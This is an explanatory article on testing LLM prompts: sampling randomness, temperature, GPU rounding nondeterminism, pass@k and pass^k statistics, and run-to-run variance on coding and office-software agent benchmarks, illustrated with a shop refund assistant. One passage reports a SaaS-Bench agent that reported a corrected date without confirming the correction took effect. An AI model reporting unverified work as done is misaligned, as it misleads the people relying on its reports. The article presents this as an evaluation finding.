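# Evaluating a prompt before deployment: random outputs, untested situations and sensitivity to wording

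## What a prompt is and what a test of it must establish

A prompt is a set of written instructions for a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies write prompts to turn one general-purpose model into many narrower products, such as an assistant that answers customers or an agent that edits code. Evaluating a prompt before deployment means estimating, before real users depend on it, how often the prompt leads to an acceptable result.

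Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. When the trained model receives a text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each has its own number in the model's vocabulary. *Tokens*, a tutorial from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, splits "The tokenizer rocks." into five tokens: "The", "token", "izer", "rocks" and the full stop. Anthropic's *Glossary* says a token for Claude is about 3.5 English characters, so a 300-word prompt is about 500 tokens. The text given to the model is its input and the text it produces is its output, and the model processes both as lists of token numbers.

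When a prompt contains a rule about refunds, a language model computes a likely continuation of a text that includes the rule and whatever the customer wrote, whereas an ordinary program would execute the rule. The continuation usually follows the rule, but the developer cannot tell how often from reading the prompt and has to measure it.

### Fixed instructions and changing inputs

For developers, a prompt is the fixed text they write once, to which their software adds each user's input. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which a prompt is anything a person types into a chatbot. In its developer guide, OpenAI compares the fixed text and the user's input to a function and its arguments in a programming language. The developer's message holds the rules, the user's message supplies the particular case, and the model gives the developer's message priority. Many applications build the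 combined text from a template. *From Prompts to Templates* (2025) describes a template as static text with placeholders that the software fills with each user's request, such as "light music for bedtime" in an app that writes songs.

A system prompt precedes the whole conversation, and the user normally does not write it. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Anthropic revises the one in Claude's apps from time to time, and that it opens every conversation, supplies up-to-date information such as the company's current products, and encourages certain behaviours. A single system prompt can precede an enormous number of conversations, so one bad sentence in it can do damage in many of them.

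Prompts also differ in how varied their inputs are. *PromptPex* (2025), a paper on automatic test generation, notes that a prompt inside a larger program often receives well-defined input from the surrounding code, whereas users can type nearly anything into a chatbot. That variety alone makes the chatbot's prompt harder to test.

### One good answer, or thousands

Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter needs only one good letter. If the first draft is poor, they can ask for changes or start again until they get one they like, and each failed attempt takes a minute. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) begin their analysis in *What Prompts Don't Say* by contrasting this kind of prompt with a developer's. An end user's prompt is typically used once and succeeds if it produces one satisfactory response, while a developer's prompt has to work across many different situations.

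The developer also no longer has someone to notice mistakes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish tools that assist a human, such as coding assistants, from systems whose output is the final action, such as customer-service chatbots. A person using an assistant reviews its output before it takes effect and catches many of the errors, whereas every failure of an automated system reaches someone. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information about bereavement fares that its chatbot had given a customer, a case they cite.

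A small invented example shows what the change from one answer to thousands does to testing. An online shop wants an assistant to answer refund questions in its chat window. No employee will read the answers, and the shop will honour them. The author writes this system prompt:

> You answer refund questions for our shop. Customers can return an item for a full refund within 30 days of delivery. There are two exceptions. Faulty items qualify for a refund for one year after delivery. Clearance items do not qualify for a refund. Be friendly and brief.

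The author then tries the prompt on three cases. When a customer says a jumper that came ten days ago doesn't fit, the assistant offers a refund. When a customer no longer wants a lamp that came seven weeks ago, it politely declines to refund it. When a customer's kettle has stopped heating three months after it came, the assistant apologises and offers a refund. All three answers are right and the tone is pleasant, so the author deploys the prompt.

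This is a reasonable way to begin, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that teams get surprisingly far on manual testing and intuition while building a prototype. But the author has applied the letter-writer's standard, under which a few good answers are enough, to a prompt that will answer thousands of people.

### The quantity to estimate

We can send one input x, the exact message about the kettle, many times while keeping the prompt, the model and its settings fixed. Each generation is one run. Some runs may produce an acceptable answer and others may not. Over a very large number of runs, the acceptable share settles at a value between 0 and 1, called the success probability of x and written p(x). We can't observe p(x) directly, but the natural estimate from K runs is the number of acceptable ones divided by K.

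Testing a prompt requires a definition of "acceptable". In the kettle example, an acceptable answer offers the refund, gives no false deadline and stays civil. An input together with a statement of what an acceptable output must do is a test case, and a collection of test cases is an evaluation set. (Anthropic calls a test case a "task" and a run a "trial".) If the shop later lets the assistant issue refunds itself, which would make it an agent, the definition must cover what it did as well as what it wrote, because a message announcing a refund is not acceptable if the shop's database contains no refund.

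The shop will receive many different inputs, some much more often than others. Let w(x) be the share of expected use that consists of input x, so that all the shares add up to 1. The average success probability is then

average = sum over all x of w(x) · p(x)

The author should have been estimating the chance that the next customer gets an acceptable answer. Nobody can list every possible message, so in practice people group them into scenarios. Suppose that 70% of customers ask about an ordinary return within the 30 days, 20% are too late, and 10% fall under one of the exceptions. If the assistant succeeds every time on the ordinary returns, 80% of the time on the late ones and 40% of the time on the exceptions, the next customer's chance of getting an acceptable answer is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.90.

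The average depends on the weights as much as on the probabilities. After a big clearance sale, the exceptions might rise to 30% of the traffic and the ordinary returns fall to 50%. The average would then drop to 0.78, although the prompt and the model had not changed. An evaluation set with equally many cases from each scenario would give 0.73, which matches neither month's average. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) summarises a related distinction made by the US standards institute NIST, between accuracy on the items of a particular benchmark and generalised accuracy. An evaluation set's pass rate, the share of runs on it that pass, estimates the average in use only to the extent that the set resembles that use.

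### Two ways to be right 90% of the time

Even an exactly known average doesn't show how a prompt's failures are spread across questions. For example, two prompts could both average 90% acceptable answers on ten equally common refund questions. Prompt A answers each question acceptably nine times in ten. Prompt B always answers nine of the questions acceptably but never the tenth, which is about a faulty item from the clearance shelf.

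| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| p(x) for questions 1 to 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| p(x) for question 10 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that a customer with question 10 gets an acceptable answer on asking again | 90% | 0% |
| Chance that one run of each question shows exactly one failure | 39% | 100% |

Accuracy alone does not distinguish these two prompts. Rabanser and colleagues stress that an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. Their measure of consistency does separate the two. For each task they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate over repeated runs, and then average the results. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. Prompt A would score 0.64 and Prompt B would score 1. The measure therefore rewards a prompt for failing consistently,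 which is useful because predictable failures are easier to repair.

To repair Prompt B, someone reads the tenth question and sees that the two exceptions conflict, because a faulty clearance item qualifies under one sentence and is excluded by the next. The shop decides how to treat such items and the author adds a line to the prompt. This may raise p(x) for that question from 0 to 1, whereas running the old prompt more often would have left it at 0.

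Prompt A's failures don't point to any such sentence, since each question usually gets a right answer. If the software instead generates three answers and uses the majority verdict on the refund, the chance of a right verdict rises from 90% to about 97%, provided the three runs fail independently. Majority voting wouldn't fix Prompt B's failures, because all three runs would give the same wrong answer. For Prompt A, the shop could also have ordinary code, rather than the model, count the days since delivery.

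Most real prompts will be a mixture of the two. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. This is a reason to keep the results for each test case as well as the total. The total also doesn't show which users are affected by the failures. Prompt A fails every user occasionally, while Prompt B fails the same group every time.

### What three good answers leave open

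The author's trial of a prompt has several separate shortcomings as a measure of its average performance, and fixing one generally does not help with the others.

Outputs are random and the author ran each question only once, so one good answer about the kettle is weak evidence about p(x), the probability of a good answer to that question. A good answer is expected if p(x) is 0.99 and unsurprising if it is 0.5. If the prompt's true average were only 70% and the three questions were a random sample of what customers ask, all three answers would still be right about a third of the time (0.7³ is 0.34).

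The author made up the test cases with the prompt's own rules in mind, so they weren't a random sample. None of them concerned a clearance item, so half of the exceptions went live untested. Untried situations would remain a problem even if the model gave identical answers every time. Customers will ask about two items in one message, count the 30 days from the purchase instead of the delivery, or call a coat faulty because they dislike the colour. In some of these cases the prompt contains no answer, an omission that Yang and colleagues call underspecification. A much larger test can have the same weakness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* recounts that in April 2026 the company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, after weeks of internal tests had shown no regressions. Anthropic withdrew the line four days later when broader tests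 showed a loss of quality.

The wording of a prompt is also arbitrary. "Clearance items do not qualify for a refund" could as easily have been "We cannot refund clearance items". Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning may still change p(x). If the shop deploys one prompt and never edits it, testing that exact wording seems sufficient. But when the author compares two prompts, one may score better because of a lucky phrase rather than a better idea, and the results may no longer hold after a colleague tidies up the text. Customers also vary their wording, which no developer can control. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure consistency over identical runs separately from robustness to paraphrase, such as whether "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" get the same treatment.

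The grader, meaning whatever decides whether an output is acceptable, is another source of error besides the assistant's random outputs, untried situations and arbitrary wording. In the trial, the grader was the author, who read quickly and hoped for a good result. A friendly, fluent reply that miscounts the days is easy to accept when read that way. If 80% of the answers are acceptable and the author overlooks half of the bad ones, the measured pass rate is 90%. A program or a second language model (a judge model) can also grade wrongly, though it makes different kinds of mistakes.

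Messing puts these into one framework, which treats the test items, the prompt's wording, the repeated runs and the choice of judge model as separate sources of variation in a single measurement. Adding test items averages out the differences between items, but the variation from wording shrinks only if the tester tries several wordings, and the variation from the judge shrinks only if the tester uses several judges. Even if the judges agree, they may all be wrong. Messing treats whether a judge is correct, and whether the items cover what matters, as questions of validity. The tester cannot answer these by repeating the test and needs outside evidence, such as verdicts from people who know the shop's refund policy.

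## Why the same prompt gives different outputs

Most software that runs a language model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model computes. Two customers who send the shop the same message can therefore get different answers. Developers can turn off this random choice with some models, but rounding errors in the arithmetic can still change the output.

### How scores become a reply

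Suppose a customer writes, "My jumper came four weeks ago. Can I still return it?" Four weeks is 28 days, so the shop's rules allow a refund. The reply so far is "Thanks for getting in touch. You", and the software needs the next token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, describe the steps. The model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A score can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then converts the scores z into probabilities that add up to 1:

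P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j / T)

Here exp(z) means the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power z, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. To keep the numbers small, suppose only three tokens are in contention. "Can" has a score of 2, "may" has 1 and "cannot" has 0. At temperature 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "can" gets a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. The rounded results at three temperatures are:

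| Temperature | "can" | "may" | "cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

At a given temperature, the probabilities of the tokens depend only on the differences between their scores. A token that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely at temperature 1 and 7.4 times as likely at temperature 0.5.

The software then generates a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 selects "can", one between 0.67 and 0.91 selects "may", and anything higher selects "cannot". The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the longer text. After "cannot", the most likely continuation is a polite refusal, because the model is continuing a sentence that is already a refusal. One random number has probably determined the answer this customer gets. In an agent,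 it can also determine what the agent does next. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a support agent in which a few tokens determine whether it looks up an order or escalates the dispute to a human.

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities of "can" and "may" add up to 0.91, so the software drops "cannot" and rescales the other two to 0.73 and 0.27.

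The success probability p(x) is the total probability of all the acceptable replies. The probability of each reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. If "can" and "may" always lead to an acceptable reply to the jumper message and "cannot" never does, p(x) is 0.91 at temperature 1 and 0.98 at 0.5. A lower temperature makes the most likely answer more frequent, whether or not it is right, so it helps here because the model gives "can" the highest score. If we swap the scores of "can" and "cannot", lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts p(x) from 0.33 to 0.13.

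Long replies are rarely identical across runs, even when every token is nearly certain. If each of 200 tokens has a 99% chance of matching in a second run, the chance that all 200 match is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so further differences become much more likely. Most of these differences are harmless. For example, "You can still return it" and "Yes, a return is fine" are equally good answers, and a tester should accept both. Hydari and Iqbal therefore recommend separating differences in wording from differences in action.

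Random sampling can also be repeatable. The random numbers come from an algorithm that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal supply code that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on an ordinary processor. With matching seeds and software versions, the copies should sample identical text. Reusing a seed is less certain to reproduce the same text on a commercial service, where the provider may change its hardware or software at any time.

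Sometimes the input changes without anyone noticing. The shop's software might add today's date or the customer's order history to the text the model receives. The same message sent on day 29 and day 31 then results in two different inputs, and the right answer changes too. To check whether the model itself varies, a tester has to keep the added text the same.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

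The softmax formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so at that setting software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. In practice, the same input often still gives different outputs, even though no token is drawn at random.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, which end just before Feynman's place of birth. At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City.

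The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A computer that keeps three digits would round 1,230 + 4 = 1,234 back to 1,230, and adding another 4 would give 1,230 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238 would round to 1,240. The total therefore depends on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. When Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the true answer of zero.

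A language model performs a huge number of such additions for every token, on chips called GPUs that have many cores. To use the cores efficiently, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. Each core can handle complete sums if the batch is large, but some cores would sit idle if it is small. The software may then split one long sum between several cores and combine the partial results, which changes the order of addition. Because the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, their traffic can change a customer's answer, although none of their text leaks into it.

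Thinking Machines Lab points out that when a model generates text, the software doesn't normally add results from GPU cores in the order they arrive. The more familiar explanation, that outputs vary because this order is unpredictable, therefore doesn't usually apply. When the lab repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical down to the last bit. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would give the same outputs, but a single user controls only one of those requests.

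The resulting errors are tiny and matter only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore selected a different word in each run, and the two answers diverged from there.

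Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the kernels (low-level GPU programs) that add up numbers so that they use the same order for every batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved kernel cut that to 42 seconds, still about 60% slower than the standard, though the lab had not tried hard to optimise it.

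### How much numerical precision matters

Yuan and colleagues measured how these errors affect test scores. They ran four small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. They also compared number formats. BF16, a common choice for running language models, uses 16 bits per number and keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, while FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps about seven.

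The largest variation came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. Two models without such reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same problems. A longer text has more places where two tokens are almost equally likely, and Yuan and colleagues found that such near-ties were common in the reasoning models.

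The 9-point figure should be interpreted cautiously because the test has only 30 problems, so three changed answers move the score by 10 points. On 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points. Individual answers still changed, but the changes largely cancelled out over more problems. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several times and reporting the mean with error bars, or computing in FP32 if the tester uses a single greedy run. They also offer a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and computes in 32.

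Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a very small Qwen model's top-scoring token at each position when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. With the 16-bit number format FP16, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, all of them near-ties with less than 0.05 between the two highest scores. In a comparison of formats, BF16 produced 320 changes and FP32 none. The BF16 rate is about 1% per token, the same as in the 200-token calculation above.

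They also found that, in one set-up, none of the batch sizes they tried affected texts of 512 tokens, but a batch of 8 or 16 affected more than half of the positions in texts of 384 tokens. A developer who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty then trained models to leave a wider gap between the top two scores. This cut the changes by 35% on a set of school mathematics problems but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. An earlier method they describe, MarginGate, leaves the model unchanged and recomputes only the near-ties. On one 8-billion-parameter model, it rechecked about 19% of the tokens. MarginGate needs this extra computation for every request, whereas the training adds none when the model runs.

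Numerical errors persist at higher temperatures. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models in batches of different sizes and recorded the token probabilities instead of the text. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 shifted much less. Fu and colleagues expect this to affect sampled text too. For a refund assistant that samples its replies, though, the effect is probably minor compared with the randomness of sampling. If rounding moves the probability of "can" from 0.67 to 0.66, one customer in a hundred gets a different token, but sampling already gives a third of customers something other than "can".

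### Whether developers should want identical outputs

A perfectly repeatable answer can still be wrong. If "cannot" had the highest score for the jumper message, a deterministic assistant would wrongly refuse that customer every time. For any exact input, p(x) would be either 0 or 1, so one run would be enough to find it. But the next customer won't send that exact input. They might write "28 days ago" or "at the start of last month", and a small change of wording can alter the scores far more than a rounding error does. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, a deterministic run outputs one of them without showing how close the other's score was.

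In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that deterministic inference "kills" much of what makes language models useful. They say that a model computes a probability distribution over possible replies, so judging it by one fixed reply per input hides both its abilities and its rare failures. They distinguish three goals that people often confuse. Bitwise determinism means identical output every time. Distributional reproducibility means that different outputs keep appearing at the same rates. Semantic stability means that the meaning or the outcome stays the same while the wording varies. They want developers to aim for the last two, though they accept that bitwise determinism is indispensable for debugging and for regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work.

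The argument for testing with sampling on is strongest for rare failures. Suppose an assistant makes a serious mistake in 1% of sampled replies to some question, but its likeliest reply is fine. A test with greedy decoding will normally never show the mistake, however often the developer repeats it, but about one in a hundred customers who ask that question will see it if the deployed assistant uses sampling. A hundred sampled test runs would have about a 63% chance of showing it at least once, so it makes sense to test with the same settings that customers will get.

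The experiments by Joshi and colleagues are less convincing as a case against determinism. In one, they gave 17 models questions from GLUE, an older benchmark of language understanding, and reworded versions of the same questions, then divided each model's accuracy on the rewordings by its accuracy on the originals. For Claude, the ratio was 0.85 to 0.91 with sampling and 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding. But the sampled result was a majority vote over ten replies, while the greedy result came from a single reply. A customer of the shop gets one reply, so the relevant comparison would be between one greedy reply and the average single sample. Voting may well be worth the extra computation in some products, but that wouldn't show that randomness is good in itself.

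The two sides also disagree less than the title *Stochastic CHAOS* suggests. Batch-invariant kernels remove the variation that comes from other users' traffic, and they work with sampling as well as with greedy decoding. A developer using these kernels could run a test case with ten seeds, see ten different replies, and exactly reproduce any that turn out to be wrong. This would also give Joshi and colleagues the distribution they want to measure. Where the kernels are available, this approach seems better than either extreme.

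### Which settings developers can still change

Many developers no longer have this choice because the newest models restrict the relevant settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature, top-p and top-k out of their requests, and some values produce an error. Anthropic's reference for its Ruby programming library says that no model released after Claude Opus 4.6 supports setting top-p or accepts top-k.

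OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from a request unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none", which turns off the model's reasoning before it answers. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so developers can't set a temperature for them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has fixed both temperature and top-p for Kimi K2.6.

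Seeds offer little help on commercial services. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a "fingerprint" that helps developers notice changes to its systems, but promised only "mostly consistent" outputs. A developer who runs an openly available model on their own hardware has far more control and can set the temperature, fix the seed and install batch-invariant kernels.

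A shop that builds its assistant on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra can't switch to greedy decoding. These models also generate reasoning before the reply, so two runs have many more tokens in which to diverge. An agent's actions can differ between runs for the same reasons, as can a judge model's verdicts when one of these models does the grading. The shop can still estimate p(x) for the jumper message from repeated runs.

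## What a single run hides

In the worked example above, the assistant answers the message about the four-week-old jumper correctly with probability 0.91 at temperature 1. A tester who sends it once will probably record a pass. The tester would probably also record a pass for a message that the assistant answers correctly only six times in ten. Telling the two messages apart takes repeated runs, usually more than people expect.

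### Repeated runs as coin tosses

If the prompt, the model and the settings stay fixed, repeated runs of one test case behave like tosses of a biased coin that lands heads with probability p, short for p(x). The binomial formula gives the chance of exactly c successes in m runs:

P(c successes) = C(m, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(m − c)

Here C(m, c) is the number of ways to choose c runs out of m. The chance that all m runs succeed is simply p^m:

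| Success probability p | 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 22% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.995 | 99.5% | 98.5% | 95% | 86% |

A single pass is only 1.5 times as likely from a case that passes 90% of the time as from one that passes 60% of the time, but a single failure is four times as likely from the less reliable case. Testers who rerun a failed case until it passes, and then record the pass, therefore discard their most informative result.

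A case that passes with probability p = 0.9 will pass all ten of ten runs only 35% of the time, so a tester who requires a perfect record will reject it about two times in three. The tester should consider that rejection rate before adopting the requirement, which may be right for refunds but too strict for song titles.

The coin comparison fails if one run affects the next. If an agent issues a refund in the shop's test database, the next run starts with different data, so the tester has to reset the database between runs.

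### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a case succeeds in all n runs. Its failure rate q = 1 − p could still be above zero, and we can work out how far above. A case with failure rate q produces n successes in a row with probability (1 − q)^n. By convention, we rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest rate we can't rule out satisfies

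(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

If a prompt produces no failures in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is about 10% after 30 clean runs (9.5% without the approximation), 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. The approximation is poor for very small n, but the exact equation, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, still works. It gives an upper bound of 63% after three clean runs and 95% after one.

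After thirty clean runs, the 10% figure is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate may be far lower, since a case that never fails would also produce thirty clean runs. The same arithmetic applies to many different inputs run once each, provided the tester draws them at random from real use, but the limit is then on the average failure rate across inputs.

A failure rate too low to show up in a small test can still produce many failures in deployment. If the assistant fails 0.5% of the time and answers 20,000 questions a day, it will make about 100 mistakes a day. Twenty test runs would have only a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.995^20) of revealing at least one failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 600 runs.

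### At least one success, or all of them

Some products need only one good attempt, while others need every attempt to work. Testers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, for the first situation and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, for the second. For a single case where each run succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

The tester doesn't know p and has only c successes in m runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, use these estimators for each case and then average over the cases:

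pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

The denominator counts every way of picking k of the m runs. C(m − c, k) counts the picks that contain only failures, and C(c, k) counts those that contain only successes.

Suppose the kettle question succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and k is 3. There are 120 ways to pick three runs. Only two runs failed, so every pick contains at least one success and pass@3 is 1. In 56 of the picks, all three runs succeed, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 0.47. Three new runs could still all fail, even though the pass@3 estimate is 1. If p is 0.8, this will happen in about one of every 125 sets of three.

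Putting the observed rate directly into the formula for pass^k, which gives 0.8³ = 0.51, is simpler but overstates pass^k on average. For example, with p = 0.5, two runs and k = 2, the true value is 0.25. The simple method gives 1 when both runs succeed (a quarter of the time), 0.25 when exactly one does (half the time) and 0 when neither does, so it averages 0.375. The estimator above gives 1 when both succeed and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25.

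Pass@k suits a product in which someone or something can recognise a good attempt. A programmer can generate five patches and keep one that passes the tests, and the letter-writer of the first section can pick the best of three drafts. The refund assistant has no such filter, and each customer gets one answer. For this product, pass@1, the average success probability, is the chance that the next customer gets an acceptable answer, and pass^k is the chance that k customers with the same question all do. Quoting pass@k instead would be badly misleading, because with p = 0.3, pass@10 is 97% while pass^10 is about six in a million.

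The two measures together also show the difference between prompts A and B in the first section. Prompt A fails at random, so its pass@3 is 0.999 but its pass^3 is only 0.73. Prompt B always fails the same question, so it scores 0.9 on both. A wide gap between the measures means that the same question can pass on one run and fail on another.

### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology measured how much luck affects results on SWE-Bench-Verified, a widely used test of coding agents. It consists of 500 real problems reported by users of open-source software. The agent edits the code, and automated tests check whether the fix works. The researchers tried three openly available models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and Mistral's Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds (the software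 that lets a model use tools), at both temperature zero and a recommended higher temperature. Each of these 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

Most published scores come from a single round. In this experiment, the best and worst of ten identical rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold averaged 31.4%, but a researcher who ran only one round could have reported anything from 28.8% to 32.4%. A claimed improvement of two or three points may therefore be due only to chance.

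Setting the temperature to zero did not make the results more consistent. The standard deviation between rounds was 1.0 to 1.8 points, no lower than with sampling. DeepSWE-preview also solved only 20.4% of the tasks at temperature zero, compared with 31.4% at temperature 1, so a developer who tested at zero and deployed at 1 would have greatly underestimated the agent. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both settings.

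The runs separated early, typically within the first 1% of the text. Half of the compared pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs had diverged by about token 5 at temperature 1 and by about token 56 at temperature zero. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature zero agreed for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first looked in one file, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and fixed the problem.

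Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the change of phrase. That is plausible, but one pair of runs can't establish it, because the first run might also have recovered later. Restarting the agent many times from each phrase and comparing the success rates would show whether the phrase matters.

The role of luck is clearer across tasks. DeepSWE-preview with the other scaffold, R2E-Gym, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In a typical set of five runs, 47% of the tasks failed every time, 15.5% succeeded every time, and the remaining 37% had mixed results. If every task had had the same success probability of 0.344, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 under 1%. The agent is therefore a mixture of the earlier prompts A and B, with many tasks that had the same result in every run and a large group that varied. Devstral-2 with the simpler scaffold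 was steadier, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

From the variation between rounds, the researchers calculated how many rounds each of two agents needs before a real difference between them is likely to show. With a standard deviation σ between rounds and a true difference Δ, the number per agent is

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

rounded up. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. The columns use the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in the experiment:

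| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 rounds | 36 rounds | 51 rounds |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. These figures assume 500 tasks per round, so they don't apply to a small evaluation set. With 20 cases that each succeed 90% of the time, the standard deviation between rounds would be 6.7 points. The calculation also covers only the randomness of the runs, so it shows which agent is better only on these particular tasks.

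### Longer tasks

Retries also help agents that operate office software. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 106 tasks in 23 business applications, most of them requiring more than 100 steps. For the four models they ran repeatedly, the best of three runs scored about 8 points higher than a single run, with partial credit for each checkpoint reached. No model fully completed more than 3.8% of the tasks. The benchmark's hidden scoring checks identified the best run, so a business would need equally good checks to get the same gain.

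Shi and colleagues explain the low completion rates with the same formula as pass^k. If a task has 12 checkpoints and the agent passes each with probability 0.95, it completes the whole task with probability 0.95^12, or about 54%. In one expense claim, the agent entered a bill's date as 19 March instead of 20 March. It noticed the mistake and planned a correction, but it reported the right date without ever confirming that the correction had worked. The agent didn't complete the task but received 80% of the credit.

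The formula assumes that checkpoints fail independently, and another of their examples shows that they often don't. An agent registered a client as a person rather than a company, and four later checks on invoices, payments and balances failed as a result. When failures cluster like this, the agent completes more tasks than the formula predicts from its average checkpoint pass rate. In the extreme case, where all 12 checkpoints pass or fail together, it would complete 95% of tasks. The calculation is a good reason to distrust partial credit, but it predicts p(x) poorly for a long task, and whole runs are a better guide.

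### How a stable total hides unstable cases

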